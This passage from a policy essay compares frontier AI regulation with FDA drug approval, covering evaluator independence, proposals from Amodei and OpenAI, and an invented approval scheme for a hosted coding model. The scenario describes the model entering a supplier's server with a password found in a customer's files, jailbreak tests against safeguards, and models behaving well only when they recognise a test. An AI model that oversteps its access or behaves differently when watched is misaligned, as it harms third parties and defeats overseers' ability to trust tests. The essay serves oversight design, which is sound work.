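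Once copies of a model are in circulation, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep using it. The developer also can't add safeguards to those copies, block particular users or read logs to find out what has gone wrong. With a hosted model, the developer can do all of these without withdrawing it completely.

A published model may matter less over time as stronger models replace it and defenders learn to resist it. But some uses do not require the strongest model. A model that can help someone break into an unpatched hospital network will still be able to do so for as long as such networks exist.

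## Combining the parts in a rule for AI models

No law in force gives a frontier AI model an approval with all six parts: a trigger, a review date, an evidence duty, a decision standard, a default rule and a power of withdrawal. The European Union comes closest. Companies that have signed its code of practice must update their Model Reports on a schedule and after serious incidents, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. But a model stays on the market while its report is late. American state laws require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but let them decide whether to release a model.

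### The main proposals

Many proposals borrow from the FDA. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that regulators approve the most capable models at several points between development and sale, with the burden of proof on the developer. The American AI Now Institute also drew on the FDA in 2024, and stressed that the agency has the most leverage before a product goes on sale.

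Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain where that leverage comes from. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. A firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has reason to behave well after approval, since the same regulator will decide on its next product. This second incentive could be stronger in AI, where a developer might need several approvals a year.

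*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that permits one AI system to do one job in one jurisdiction. The certificate covers the system's permitted actions, human supervisors and shutdown mechanisms as well as the model, so adding new tools could take the system outside its approval. Each system is scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and must reach a threshold on all five. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach the threshold, so a developer that tests too little would fail.

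Nobody has tried this scheme, and its scoring needs work. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm but requires the score to be above a threshold, which would favour dangerous systems unless someone inverts the scale. The certificate also relies on cryptographic records, which can show whether anyone altered a test result afterwards but not whether the test was any good.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing that would go beyond the president's voluntary scheme, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, he outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they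 start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to admit outside evaluators, wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors, and accept limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

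Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that this comes close to a licence to train. It would cover dangers that begin before release. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and run it. However, none of the five principles in Stanton's summary sets a date for re-examining a model already on sale.

| Part | Licence modelled on the FDA's | Saparning's certificate | Amodei's outline |
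|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reports of side effects can prompt action | Serious incident, faulty evidence, change of scope or new threshold | A new frontier model enters training or internal use |
| Review date | None for most drugs | Expiry date on every certificate | None given |
| Evidence duty | Trials before approval, often more afterwards | Required types of evidence, in tamper-evident records | Risk assessments and mandatory tests |
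| Decision standard | Benefits outweigh risks | Five scores, each above a threshold | No "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Default rule | The drug stays on sale | Permission ends on the expiry date | The model stays in use until the government acts |
| Power of withdrawal | Regulator | Regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators | Government, through a defined process |

Several bills are competing in Congress. The one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would create a federal testing programme that expires after seven years. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated a broader safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrides state AI laws. Such an override could remove a state's audit requirement without replacing it. Amodei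 wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

OpenAI published its own framework in 2026, which centres on a stronger federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the framework's obligations are really a sequence, though they look like a list, and that the later steps depend on earlier ones OpenAI left out. Any approval scheme has this problem, because a deadline for an independent test is useless until independent testers exist. OpenAI's leaders later published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They want shared limits on AI capabilities, raised only as developers prove their safeguards, but Parekh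 notes that they don't say who would enforce the limits.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Newsweek that he expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

### Where the drug model fits badly

A regulator has to know what a product is to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule. But customers may be running different versions of a language model, so an incident at one customer may reveal little about the risk at another.

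Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, which has established measurements and known rates. AI evaluators have to imagine many of the harms they test for and may leave out one that later occurs. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

Finally, a regulator has to be able to see the tests. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, patients and a registration with the FDA, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and keep an unwelcome result to itself. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need a lot of computing power, but detection gets harder as developers learn to train capable models with less.

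Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation for AI is premature, though not impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from sale. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Governments could build AI regulation in the same order, starting with incident reports and the power to withdraw models. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the danger that the first severe AI accident might be hard to recover from.

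### Who judges the evidence

Developers now mostly judge their own evidence, but Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei himself should set the pace, because his company, Anthropic, is leading the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

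Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

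METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence behind the conclusions is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read all of the evidence without publishing it.

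Who pays the evaluator is a separate problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture could lose a great deal by publishing a finding that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

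Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The more serious objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. American agencies also employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, as Carpenter and Ezell report. (Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.)

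In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will make yearly independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028, so a company there can no longer end outside scrutiny by withdrawing an invitation. A yearly audit may still examine a model the company has already replaced. And if developers pick their own auditors, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

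### An invented approval, January to December

The following design is an illustration. No law requires it and no company has adopted it. It applies to the hosted coding model from earlier sections, which has 500 customers and approval to work inside their networks. The director of approvals at a national AI regulator makes the decisions. An evaluator assigned by the regulator runs the tests and reports the results, but does not decide how to respond.

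Each claim in the risk assessment supports one permission, and the company loses that permission if the claim fails its check or the check is late:

| Claim | Checked | Permission it supports | If the check fails or is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop at least 90% of cyber jailbreak attempts | Monthly | Sale to unverified customers | Verified customers only |
| With its safeguards on, the model cannot take over a hardened network unaided | Quarterly | Access to customers' networks | No network access |
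| The model does not enter other companies' systems unasked | Quarterly | Unattended work | A person approves every command |
| The company can cut off any customer within an hour | Yearly | Sale to new customers | No new customers |

The January assessment's fifth claim was that no freely downloadable model is as good at breaking into networks as the assessed model. No permission here depends on that claim, because if it were false, the restrictions would protect less, which is if anything a reason to loosen them.

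Every quarter, the company must give the evaluator the version of the model in service, and the evaluator runs it 60 times against a simulated hardened network. Sixty runs without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 60 runs cost about $10,000, though building the network costs far more. Each month, the company must also report how many jobs the model has done, every suspected break-in, and how many of the evaluator's unannounced staged break-ins its monitors caught.

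Any of three events forces an early review: a confirmed entry into a third party's system, a score of more than half the steps in an attack on the hardened network, or a change to the model's weights, tools or running time that the approval does not list.

#### April: a late evaluation

The company hands over its model three weeks late, so the results due on 15 April arrive on 5 May. The model passes, but every customer is without network access for 20 days, starting on 16 April.

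Suppose that this costs each customer $50 a day, or $500,000 in total. With the figures used earlier for the review interval, there is about a 12% chance that an assessment has gone wrong within three months, and a wrong one costs $40 million a year. If the suspension prevents all of that harm, its expected benefit is

$$0.12\times \$40\text{ million}\times\frac{20}{365}\approx \$260{,}000.$$

Taken alone, the suspension costs about twice what it saves, so the director will be under pressure to waive it. The same will be true of each later test that is late, and a director who waives the rule every time has in effect returned to the system that left drugs on sale for years with their trials overdue. The suspension is worth having because it makes the company deliver its model on time in July. The regulation should therefore impose it automatically and give the director no power to waive it.

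An automatic rule is unfair if the evaluator caused the delay, so the design allows one 14-day extension in that case. A company might then try to overload the evaluator with late documents, and somebody will have to decide who caused a delay.

#### August: a serious incident

On 11 August the company's monitors catch the model entering a supplier's server with a password it found in a customer's files. The evaluator confirms this from the logs within 72 hours, and unattended work stops for all customers.

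The model has done 250,000 jobs, and the monitors have caught 40% of the staged break-ins. One detected break-in therefore suggests a true rate of about ten per million jobs. The January approval allows unattended work to resume after an incident only if the company can show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 20 per million. The company repairs the model, which means that the old record no longer applies. By the rule of three, the repaired version needs

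$$n=\frac{3}{0.4\times 0.00002}=375{,}000$$

jobs without a detected break-in. At about 33,000 jobs a month, that takes more than 11 months. If the company improves its monitors so that they catch 80% of staged break-ins, it needs only half as many jobs and less than six months. The standard thus rewards a company for looking harder, whereas a rule that simply counted incidents would punish it.

The design fails when a person must approve every command, because the model then does no unattended work and produces no direct evidence about how it behaves unattended. The company can count the commands that people refuse, but tired people approve commands without reading them. The director could let a random sample of customers resume unattended work under close monitoring, but that would expose those customers' suppliers to a risk the suppliers never accepted. Without such a trial, the permission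 may stay suspended until the model is obsolete.

#### October: a stronger successor

In October the company finishes a stronger model, which completes 70% of the steps of an attack on the hardened network. The new model needs its own approval, and the company can't rely on the previous model's clean runs to get it. The August standard also applies, so the company can't escape an unfinished investigation by changing the model's name. The director approves the new model for 50 verified customers, without network access.

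The evaluator uses the new model to write jailbreaks for the October safeguards test, and the old model's safeguards now stop only 84% of them. From the next day, the company can sell the old model only to verified customers.

However, the design covers only what customers use, and the company has been using the new model for its own research since August. For the same reason, the design would not have covered the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The rule would have to apply from the start of internal use, as Amodei's outline does.

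The evaluator may also run out of time, because the design requires 21 scheduled checks a year. If each of the eight quarterly tests takes a team two weeks, testing one model takes 16 weeks a year, and testing three takes nearly the whole year. The default also works only for hosted models, not for published weights.

### Objections and replies

A company may be unwilling to build a product on permissions it could lose every quarter, and investors may be unwilling to fund it. Fixing the standards in January removes some of that uncertainty because the company knows which results would end which permission, though the results could still be bad. But American developers don't have a stable system now. LawAI says it is a serious problem to use legal powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. A published standard would at least be more predictable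 than those powers.

Reviews can also become a formality. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An automatic loss of access gives a company a reason to finish its tests, but the company can still do them badly. An evaluator who has run the same simulation for two years may stop looking for anything new. Staged break-ins help because the director knows the right answer in advance and can see who missed it.

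Frequent review is easier for large firms. A $2 million review is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a company with ten employees. A regulator could require reviews only of models above a capability threshold and charge fees in proportion to revenue, but this would solve only part of the problem. Small firms that build on another company's model would still have trouble because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, they often lack the inside information needed for thorough testing. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few firms, because a regulator can monitor only so many. If they are right, a regulator's job might be easier if small firms disappeared.

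Models may behave well because they recognise a test, so the invented approval also uses records of real jobs. A model that misbehaves only when it believes its actions are real should eventually do so in those jobs. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, though Carpenter and Ezell found in 2024 that most such work had used small models. Neither method reliably catches a model that waits for a rare opportunity, so a clean record should count for less as models get better at telling tests from real work.

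Foreign rivals could take advantage of a strict rule. Carpenter and Ezell expect some laboratories to move to countries whose requirements are cheaper to meet, and argue that AI needs common international rules more than medicine does because its harms spread more easily. To address foreign competition, Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with controls on exporting chips to China and better protection against the theft of model weights. A rule about market access would also bind foreign companies that want to sell in the country, as the FDA's rules do, but it would not stop anyone from downloading a foreign model. Other countries may eventually move closer to a strict regulator's standards, as Europe did with drug approval after once being laxer than the United States.

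A promise to revise an approval later makes it easier to grant one now. The FDA approved Exondys 51 on very weak evidence partly because a later trial was supposed to determine whether the drug worked. The best protection is to restrict early approvals to permissions that a company can take back before much harm occurs, such as a coding model's network access. Some harms could be enormous the first time they happened, and no later review could undo them. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, its first approval should meet the standard that the regulator would apply if no later review were planned.
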